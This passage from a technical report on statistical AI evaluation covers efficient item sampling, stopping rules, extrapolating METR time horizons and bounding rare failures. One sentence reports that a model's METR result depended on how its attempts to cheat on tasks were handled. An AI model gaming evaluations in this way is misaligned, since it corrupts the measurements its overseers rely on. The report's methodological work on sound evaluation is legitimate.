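| Preference for C and D | Weighted results | 75% | 92 points |
| Equal chances | Predictions plus errors | 75% | 35 points |
| Preference for C and D | Predictions plus weighted errors | 75% | 28 points |

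The last method needs fewer than half as many draws as simple random sampling for the same precision, but this advantage depends on good predictions. Suppose the system unexpectedly fails task A, so its true score is 50%. The estimate is still correct on average, but the standard deviation of one draw rises to 77 points, compared with 50 for simple random sampling. There is also a 35% chance that ten draws never include A, and in those cases the estimate averages 74%, which is far too high.

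### Factorized Active Querying

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, turn this estimator into a complete procedure, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). It estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions that earlier models have already answered:

1. Fit a factor model to the past results, as in matrix completion, with a short list of numbers for each model and each question.
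2. Start the new model with the average of the past models' numbers.
3. Give each question a probability of selection. One consideration is how uncertain its answer is, measured by √(p(1 − p)). Another is how much the answer would improve the estimate of the new model's numbers, which counts most at the start and later drops out. A small part of the probability, 5% by default, is always spread evenly over all questions.
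4. Draw a question, put it to the new model, and calculate the contribution from the formula above, using the prediction made before the answer was known.
5. Update the new model's numbers and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.
6. Average the contributions and calculate a confidence interval from how much they vary.

The √(p(1 − p)) rule selects a question with a 50% chance of a correct answer 2.3 times as often as one with a 95% chance, although the first question gives 5.3 times as much information about ability at equal discrimination. Estimating a score on the whole test requires a weaker preference for such questions than estimating ability does, because the easy questions also count toward the score.

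As with the difference estimator, the correction in step 4 keeps bad predictions from biasing the estimate, though they still widen the interval. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased at every budget, but their guarantee on the interval's coverage is approximate and holds only for large samples. They also checked a simple bound that would hold at any sample size, but with 1,200 answers it gave a margin of ±157 percentage points, which is useless for a score between 0% and 100%.

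Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for openly available models. They used the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. With a complete history, random sampling needed four to five times as many questions to match FAQ's precision. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave the same precision as about 7,500 chosen at random. Even the best of several established methods, chosen with hindsight for each budget, needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as FAQ for the same precision. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets, and did not decline systematically for newer models.

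The gain is smaller when fewer past results are available. FAQ kept a substantial lead over the established methods with 12% to 42% of the past results, but only a modest one with 0.1%. In a cold-start test on GPQA, it had no past results for the factor model and inferred each question's numbers from similar MMLU-Pro questions. In that test, 100 answers were worth at most 132 randomly chosen ones. Wu and colleagues do not expect an improvement over random sampling when there is no history or other source of useful predictions.

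An evaluator with 20 runs should be cautious about these results, because the smallest budget in the main experiments was about 240 questions. FAQ estimates accuracy on the benchmark itself, so its interval leaves out uncertainty about other tasks of the same kind.

### Better predictions or better choices

FAQ combines two improvements, predicting the result on every item and choosing deliberately which items to run. Experiments with another method, BayesAME, show how much each contributes. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) puts two items in the same group if each past model got the same score on both. It treats the new model's ability on each group as unknown, with a prior whose mean is the past models' average score. Abilities are correlated across groups with similar past scores, so a result in one group also changes the predictions for similar groups. The method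 then runs the item that should most reduce uncertainty about the total score.

With few past models, many items share the same record of passes and failures, so BayesAME can't tell them apart and chooses items at random. The table shows the estimation error for new models drawn from the same range as the past ones. It sums the errors over all sample sizes, with more weight on larger samples, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

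| Test and type of score | Random items, plain average | Random items, BayesAME estimate | Full BayesAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, right or wrong | 76.5 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, right or wrong | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, probability of right answer | 27.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

The predictions accounted for at least two thirds of the improvement in each row. They accounted for all of it on MMLU-Pro with right-or-wrong scores, because the method had fallen back on random selection. An evaluator who finds active selection too complicated can therefore get most of the benefit by sampling at random and using past results to adjust the estimate.

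Zhang, Dorner and Hardt questioned in 2025 whether choosing items beats random sampling, especially for models stronger than those in the history. Cordero Encinar and colleagues present their results as a reply. In a test where the new models were the ten best and the history contained only clearly weaker ones, the full method still reduced the error on GPQA from 81.7 to 68.9, while several competing methods did far worse than a plain average.

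BayesAME's interval is less well protected than FAQ's. When BayesAME selects items actively, it always picks the item with the highest expected gain. The other items have no chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting is impossible. If BayesAME's assumptions about the groups are wrong, the interval can be too narrow.

### Information for the money

These methods treat every item as equally expensive, which is rarely true. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found that the average item in a set of puzzles about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run as a question about world religions. They therefore divide each item's information by the average number of tokens that earlier models needed for it.

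Ranking items by information per token can reverse the order given by information alone. With a discrimination of 1.5, an item with a 50% chance of a pass gives 0.56 units of information, and an easy item with a 95% chance gives 0.11. If the first item uses 60 times as many tokens, the easy item gives about 11 times as much information per token. Choosing items only by how few tokens they use did not work well in the paper's experiments, because many of the items that use few tokens are uninformative.

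Krumdick and colleagues tested the approach on WILD, a dataset they built from the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. They fitted a version of the item response model with several abilities to 55 of the models, then used it to choose items for the other ten and to predict their scores on 112 tasks they had not attempted. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. Taking cost into account cut the number of tokens needed for an error below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

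Using eight times as many items therefore reduced the error only slightly. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, since each task's actual score came from just 128 held-out items, and part reflects strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks that general abilities don't capture. The 55 fitted models had also completed all the target tasks, so the test did not cover new tasks with no existing results. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A preliminary analysis by Krumdick and colleagues suggests that the results also hold for these models, but their token costs are harder to predict.

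The selection rule may be the most useful part for an evaluator with a costly test. It favours items that reduce the expected error on a chosen set of target tasks, so the evaluator could make the costly test the target and predict its results from inexpensive items. At least some other systems would first have to take the costly test.

### Stopping at a favourable moment

Evaluators often look at the results as they arrive and stop when they seem clear. An ordinary 95% interval is not designed for this. It has a 5% chance of missing the true value at a sample size fixed in advance, but each further look is another opportunity for a miss. For equally spaced looks at a large sample, the chance that at least one interval misses is:

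| Number of looks | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

A developer who wants to show that a system is better than its predecessor, and stops testing as soon as the confidence interval supports that claim, will report the intervals that miss the true difference in the system's favour. With no limit on the number of runs, the developer is certain to eventually claim a difference even when there is none.

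A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each result, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point. As Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain, it stays valid whatever rule the evaluator uses to stop. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns the internal workings of models, gives a simple one. After n results, the margin on either side of the observed rate is

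√(ln(2 / δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total risk of error, 0.05 for a 95% sequence. Each look uses up a share δₙ of that risk, and the shares add up to δ however long the evaluation continues. Dividing the risk this way makes the margin wide in small samples, at 50 points after 20 runs and 26 points after 100.

A tighter sequence for pass/fail results comes from imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate success rate. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at odds that would be fair if the candidate were the true rate. If it is, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the evaluator can reject any candidate against which the gambler reaches 20. When the bets follow a uniform prior, the evaluator keeps the rates whose posterior density is more than 0.05. For 14 successes in 20 runs, the resulting interval is 37% to 92%, compared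 with 48% to 85% for the Wilson interval. *CELEUS* (2026) uses bets of this kind, known as *e-processes*, to evaluate language models on selected items.

Few evaluators of costly tests need to be able to stop after any run. They can instead decide in advance to check the results four times and compute a 98.75% interval each time. If each interval has its stated coverage, the chance that any of the four misses the true value is at most 5%. Normal intervals at this level are about 27% wider than 95% intervals.

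### Bayesian stopping rules

A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the observed results, not on why the evaluator stopped. Statisticians call this the *stopping rule principle*. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) relies on this principle for optstop, an AISI software package that ends an evaluation early.

Early stopping can still mislead evaluators who follow the principle. If true success rates follow the prior distribution, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time under any stopping rule. For a single system, or with a wrong prior, they may contain it much less often. Suppose a system succeeds exactly half the time, and an evaluator with a uniform prior keeps testing until the posterior probability that the rate is above 50% reaches 95%. With an unlimited budget, the evaluator will always reach that threshold eventually.

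Optstop fits a multilevel model to the results and stops when the 97% interval for a group of items is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points. It can also stop repeating an item once that item's success rate is clear. The evaluation also ends if the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still too wide.

Pilditch tested the package in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, usually ten runs of 200 items. Stopping early removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by a mean of 0.6 percentage points and at most 2.2. The later trials added little, partly because ten runs per item is a lot when most items give the same result every time. Stopping early would save less in a plan with fewer runs per item.

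Agreement with the full run also doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage. In a separate simulation with moderate differences between items, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore says optstop controls an interval's width, not its coverage. He also warns that choosing items adaptively can invalidate the stopping decisions, so an evaluator should not combine optstop with active selection without a correction.

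When a system's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which leaves more time for a rare success to appear. If a safety test scores safe responses as 1, a system that rarely fails will have a success rate near 100%, where optstop makes no such adjustment. We would therefore score harmful responses as 1 instead.

### Precise enough, or decided

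Optstop and BayesAME stop testing when an estimate is precise. BayesAME requires a narrow interval and an estimate that has barely moved over a set number of recent items. Stopping at a precise estimate suits an evaluator who will publish a score for many readers with different purposes, but it can take many runs. For a system that succeeds half the time, a 97% interval 5 points wide takes about 1,900 independent runs.

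Many costly evaluations inform a single decision, such as whether a system needs stronger safeguards. The evaluator can stop testing as soon as the confidence interval lies entirely above or below the limit that determines the decision. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a rule to decide whether a model's error rate on a prompt is acceptable. With any valid confidence sequence, the chance of a wrong decision stays within the stated error level, even if the evaluator checks the interval after every test.

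Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a system completes a simulated attack more than 20% of the time, and the first three runs all succeed. The betting sequence with a uniform prior then covers rates from 23% to 100%. This is a very imprecise estimate, but the whole range is above 20%, so the developer can decide after three runs. If the true rate were 25%, it could easily take several hundred runs to rule out 20%, and the developer would do better to add the safeguards before then.

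The success rate observed when testing stops is a poor estimate of the system's capability, because the stopping rule ends testing when results are extreme. For example, three successes in three runs give a rate of 100%. The evaluator should report the decision with the full interval, or run a fixed number of additional trials if a reader needs the rate.

An evaluator who compares several systems can also drop them from testing one at a time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) gives a leaderboard method that removes a model once further results are no longer worth their cost. The method then freezes the evidence from that model's comparisons with others, and the guarantee for all the ranks remains valid. The evaluator can spend the remaining runs on the systems whose order is still unclear.

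## Estimates beyond the tested range

Evaluators most want to know about the newest systems and the hardest tasks, but their records mostly cover older systems and easier tasks. *Interpolation* means estimating within the range of the data used for fitting, and *extrapolation* means estimating outside it. Suppose past systems scored between 20% and 60% on a test. If a new system's other results suggest a score of about 45%, the evaluator can compare it with past systems that had similar results. If they suggest 85%, no past system is comparable, and the evaluator has to assume that the pattern among past systems continues above 60%.

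An estimate can go beyond the data in three ways:

- The system is stronger than every system in the data.
- The tasks are harder or longer than any that systems have attempted.
- The estimate is for a later date, and so for systems that do not exist yet.

The question "How often will next year's best model complete a month-long project?" involves all three. We discuss them separately because the evidence on each is different.

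### Stronger systems

An evaluator can test this kind of extrapolation by holding out the strongest systems and predicting their scores from the weaker ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) applies this test to methods that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 10% of the questions. Each method learned from 30 models that had answered every question. In the ordinary test, those 30 covered the full range of scores. In two harder tests, they came from the weakest 70% or 50% of models, and the methods predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks.

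| Method | 30 models from the full range | From the weakest 70% | From the weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++: informative questions with little overlap, then regression | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Search++: best of 10,000 random sets of questions, then regression | 1.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| AnchorPoints: typical questions, weighted average | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| gp-IRT: item response model and weighted average | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
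| Random questions, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AIPW: random questions with a bias correction | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

When the past models covered the full range, mRMR++ had slightly more than half the error of a plain average over random questions. Its error was more than twice that of the plain average when the past models came from the weakest 70%, and more than three times when they came from the weakest 50%. In both of these harder tests, only AIPW had lower error than the plain average, and the difference was within the margin of error. The plain average's lead over gp-IRT was also within the margin of error.

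mRMR++ also ranked models less accurately when the past models came from the weakest half. It put 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 8% when the past models came from the full range. The plain average got about 12% wrong in both tests.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao also left out whole families of models, such as Meta's Llama models, and predicted their scores from the other families. The mean error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.5 points. A new developer's model therefore causes these methods little trouble if its strength is within the range of the past models. (The tests of BenchPress on newer models were a milder check than hiding the strongest, because a newer model isn't always a stronger one.)

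### Why a plain average held up

Regression methods shrink predictions towards the average of past models. Suppose past models average 30% both on the whole benchmark and on the selected questions. For each point a new model scores above or below 30% on those questions, the fitted rule moves its predicted benchmark score 0.6 points from 30% in the same direction. A model that would score 34% on both gets a prediction of 32.4%, which is only 1.6 points too low. A model that would score 70% on both gets a prediction of 54%, which is 16 points too low.

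The choice of questions adds to the problem because mRMR++ favours questions that were of medium difficulty for the past models. A much stronger model may pass nearly all of them, and its answers would then be little help in estimating how strong it is.

When trained on the weakest half, mRMR++ probably erred in the same direction for most models. Its root mean square error was only 1.08 times its mean absolute error, as we would expect if nearly every prediction were off by a similar amount. The ratio is about 1.25 when errors scatter around zero by chance, and it was 1.22 for the plain average. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that mRMR++ tended to underestimate the scores of the best models even in the ordinary test.

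A plain average of random questions learns nothing from past models, so it can't learn anything misleading. AIPW does use them, but more safely. It fits a new regression for each new model, predicting the new model's result on a question from the past models' results on that question. With N questions in total and n answered,

estimate = (average result on the n answered) + ((N − n) / N) × (average prediction on the unanswered − average prediction on the answered)

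Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 62% right. The predictions average 60% on those 100 questions and 65% on the other 900, so the sample was slightly harder than the rest. The estimate is 62% + 0.9 × 5 points, or 66.5%. As with the difference estimator for automatic grades, the correction uses only the difference between two averages, so predictions that are all 10 points too low would give the same estimate.

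Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed AIPW for this situation in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). The newer results support their doubts about choosing questions. However, these results are not fully independent evidence, because Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao used leaderboard data that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had prepared.

The plain average also benefited from a large sample. For a model that is right half the time, it takes about 165 questions to get the mean error down to 3.1 points. With 20 runs, the mean error would be about 9 points, almost as large as the errors of the regression methods in the hardest test. An evaluator with 20 runs therefore still needs predictions from other results, but should expect them to be much less accurate for a system stronger than all the others.

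### Task length as a scale of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's tests have about 230 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between a second and more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times. For each model, METR (2026) fits the curve

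P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes people instead of a number fitted to AI results. The curve can therefore give a prediction for a task that no AI system has attempted, if its human time is known.

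The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Each time the task length doubles, the logit of P falls by 0.693β, which we call the slope per doubling. Two models with the same 60-minute horizon can have different slopes:

| Task length | Chance of success, slope 0.6 | Chance of success, slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 73% |
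| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 5% |

The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and about 23 minutes with a slope of 1.0. An evaluator who knows only the 50% horizon therefore can't tell which tasks the model does reliably.

In a January note from METR (2026), one of the method's main developers warns that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The measurements are least precise for the longest time horizons. METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January, but these still made up only 31 of 228 tasks. It had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Tasks were already scarce in the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in that range, between one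 and four hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the set takes more than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours comes from the shape of the fitted curve rather than from results on tasks of that length.

### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

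In March 2026, METR tested how the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 changes under other reasonable assumptions. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made horizon estimates for recent models up to 20% too high.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on a 50% horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
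| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible |

In the second row, giving the model more successes lowers its 50% horizon because of the shape of the logistic curve. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1.0, the chance of failing a one-minute task is about 1 in 13,000. Real models fail easy tasks more often than that, and the fit can only account for those failures by flattening the whole curve. A slope of 0.4 raises the chance to about 1 in 45. A flatter curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Failures on tasks of a few minutes had added about three hours to the 50% horizon, which is supposed to describe tasks of half a day. Removing them lowered that horizon to nine hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to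 over two hours.

The third row depends on very few tasks. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and most models do about as well with or without them. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a public group of five AI research tasks, including one that it completed in every attempt and its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6's drop without the public tasks simply shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

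Errors in task lengths matter most at the top of the range. According to METR, a single person's measured time is within a factor of about three of the true length 80% of the time, and a researcher's estimate is within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which makes the best models' horizons too long. To judge the size of this effect, METR added random errors to the lengths, observed how the horizon changed, and extended that trend back to zero error. Because this is itself an extrapolation, METR can't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction in the horizon.

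Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, and several raise the 80% horizon. METR notes that the new estimates generally stay within the original interval, and that the choice of tasks has a larger effect, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. We still think 12 hours is more likely too high than too low.

METR also checked each curve by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. But this check mostly tests interpolation, because other tasks of similar length usually remain in the data.

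### Beyond the longest tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In its running list of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR later put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The figure is best read as a lower bound, and it doesn't justify saying that one model has a horizon of 20 hours and another 40. In June, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat.

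The remedy is to build longer tasks. METR's newest results, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a different set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. One of the more open-ended tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Another required models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. A time horizon measured on tasks with a clear pass or fail doesn't predict results on open-ended tasks like these, even if they take equally long.

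Records from real work point to the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If we place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. The October figure is far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February.

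In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that extrapolated METR horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research. We agree about the extrapolation, but the data do not show that METR's measurements are wrong for METR's tasks, because the two organisations estimated success on different populations of tasks. The systems and software also differ, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

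Our own calculation has the weakness that METR found in its curves. A two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. The same curve puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, both far below two hours, the shortest task length in the calculation. These figures would mean that agents became hardly more reliable on short tasks, but results from 15-minute tasks would be better evidence of how agents do on them.

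### Prediction from training compute

Forecasts for later systems often start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers choose it in advance, so it is known before a model exists. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount. They estimated a *capability boundary*, a level that 98% of models with that much compute should not exceed. With z as the logarithm of training compute, the boundary is

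q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + bz)))

The estimated boundary rises from a floor of y₀ to a ceiling of y₀ + L. For models trained with 10²⁴ operations, it is 54% on the hardest problems of the mathematics test MATH and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A boundary can be more useful to a safety evaluator than an average because it indicates what a capable developer could achieve with the same resources.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided thousands of openly available models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period so that 98% of models should fall below it, then tested it on the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of that target. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models exceeded the boundary more often than intended.

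Accuracy within two percentage points is a loose standard for a boundary meant to have 98% of models below it. If only 96% of newer models are below the boundary, 4% exceed it, which is twice the intended share. In the other direction, the error can't be larger than two points, because at most 100% of models can be below the boundary. A comparison with a simpler method is more informative. The curve had an average error of 2.2 points on the next period, against 3.6 for a single fixed level applied to all models regardless of compute.

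The test also covered only one of the three forms of extrapolation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared newer and older models only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the result applies to later dates, not to larger training runs. Most of these forecasts reached about three months ahead. The researchers also evaluated 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026, and the older boundaries generally held except in mathematics. But a boundary that barely moves in three months can still be badly out of date after three years. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

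This approach is hard to apply to the leading systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public records of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 openly available systems had a time horizon. Costa selected the systems, so these shares describe only the sample. Still, seven systems are too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods or more time per task.

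### Trends that change

A trend can also appear to change because the test changed. METR measured seven systems with both the old and the new version of its tasks. Costa found that differences between systems, measured on a logarithmic scale, were about 1.2 times as large on the new version, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If horizons doubled every 7 months on the old version, they would double about every 5.8 months on the new one for the same systems. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting them could mistake the shorter doubling time for faster progress.

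Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 shared systems instead of seven. Costa's record also draws on few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the evidence. A forecaster who treated those 52 results as independent would be far too confident.

Real changes in the pace of progress are harder to account for. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the pace might have increased, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours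 for Opus 4.6, and by March she considered her forecast much too low. The Opus 4.6 estimate could partly be luck, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview followed within months.

Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which past period is representative. METR reports that horizons increased about sixfold in the nine months after it published the method, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Starting from five hours, a horizon would reach about 54 hours after a year at this pace, but less than 20 at the long-run pace. At first, a recent acceleration and a run of unusually good models fit the data about equally well.

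METR found a similar change in Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on the company's own index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. Outsiders can't judge the finding well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the figure is right, a forecast made in October 2025 from the earlier trend would have predicted only as much progress in a year as Anthropic made in about six months.

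### Making extrapolations safer

As with a learned predictor, trust in an extrapolated prediction should depend on the method's errors on systems left out of the fit. To predict the next leading system, the evaluator should leave out the strongest or newest ones. Random splits would have been badly misleading for mRMR++, whose error was about seven times as large on much stronger models. Leaving out different amounts of data also helps, because the growth in error shows how far the method can extrapolate.

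Fitting several curves helps show which conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, METR's alternative curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. The uncertainty is at least this large, because all the curves use the same tasks and can share the same errors.

Intervals should widen with distance. For a straight-line trend fitted to n past systems, the standard error of a prediction for a new system at date x is

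σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

σ is the typical scatter around the line, x̄ is the average date of the past systems, and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. Suppose ten systems appeared at two-month intervals and their horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling. The middle column of the table gives the factor by which a new system's horizon could plausibly be above or below the forecast, at 95% confidence.

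| Months after the last system | Trend continues at the same pace | Pace can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 37 |

The middle column allows for chance errors in the fitted line but assumes that the true trend does not change. For the last column, we let the pace differ from the past by a standard deviation of one doubling a year, and added the resulting variance to the square of the standard error. This allowance is modest. If horizons had been doubling twice a year and the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, they would gain an additional 1.8 doublings in a year, or 1.8 standard deviations. With this allowance, a forecast of 40 hours made a year ahead would have a range of roughly 5 to 300 hours, which is too wide for most decisions but better reflects the forecaster's uncertainty.

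A few new ground-truth results are more useful at the edge of the tested range than in the middle. Suppose an evaluator predicts a success rate of 50% and then observes 3 successes in 10 runs. If past predictions of this kind had a typical error of 8 points, the concentration formula gives κ = 38, so the ten runs get about one fifth of the weight and the combined estimate is 46%. If the prediction is an extrapolation with a typical error of 20 points, κ is about 5, so the runs get about two thirds of the weight and the combined estimate is 37%.

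The new tasks should be of lengths where the plausible curves disagree. METR's standard curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will complete 50% of 12-hour tasks, while the curve without failures on easy tasks predicts about 43%. For 48-hour tasks, the predictions are roughly 31% and 17%. Ten 48-hour tasks would be too few to choose between those two curves, but they could expose a larger error. For example, if the model completed seven of them, both curves would be in doubt, because even the higher one predicts at least seven successes only about 1 time in 80.

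Measuring the human time for each of these tasks would cost about $17,000, if three experts worked 48 hours each at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed in *TasteVal*. To extend METR's curve, an evaluator has to pay this or accept estimated lengths that may be off by a factor of four. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a system can complete a particular kind of project can skip the timing and run the system on several such projects.

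## Rare failures and repeated attempts

A failure that happens once in a million uses may still occur thousands of times a day in a widely deployed language model, as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out. An affordable test would probably not show it, so evaluators often have to estimate the failure rate from runs with no failures.

### What zero failures show

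Suppose a system has no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in n trials, the bound is approximately 3 / n.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
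| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Three million trials cost $30,000 at one cent each and $300 million at $100 each. If one of the trials fails, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same bound.

A prior gives a single estimate instead of a bound. With the uniform prior, the Beta update gives (0 + 1) / (300 + 2), or 1 in 302. But with no failures in the data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The table compares four priors after the same 300 trials. (The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1.)

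| Prior | Estimated failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 302 | 77% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 602 | 52% |
| Mean of 1 in 1,000, κ = 1,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 43% |
| Mean of 1 in 10,000, κ = 10,000 | 1 in 10,300 | 9% |

In the last row, the 300 trials moved the estimate only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,300, so it still comes almost entirely from the prior.

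Even with a uniform prior, trials without a failure give little reassurance about long use. After n such trials, the chance that the next n will also have none is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is about 50% for any large n.

### The limits of testing for very reliable software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft, that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

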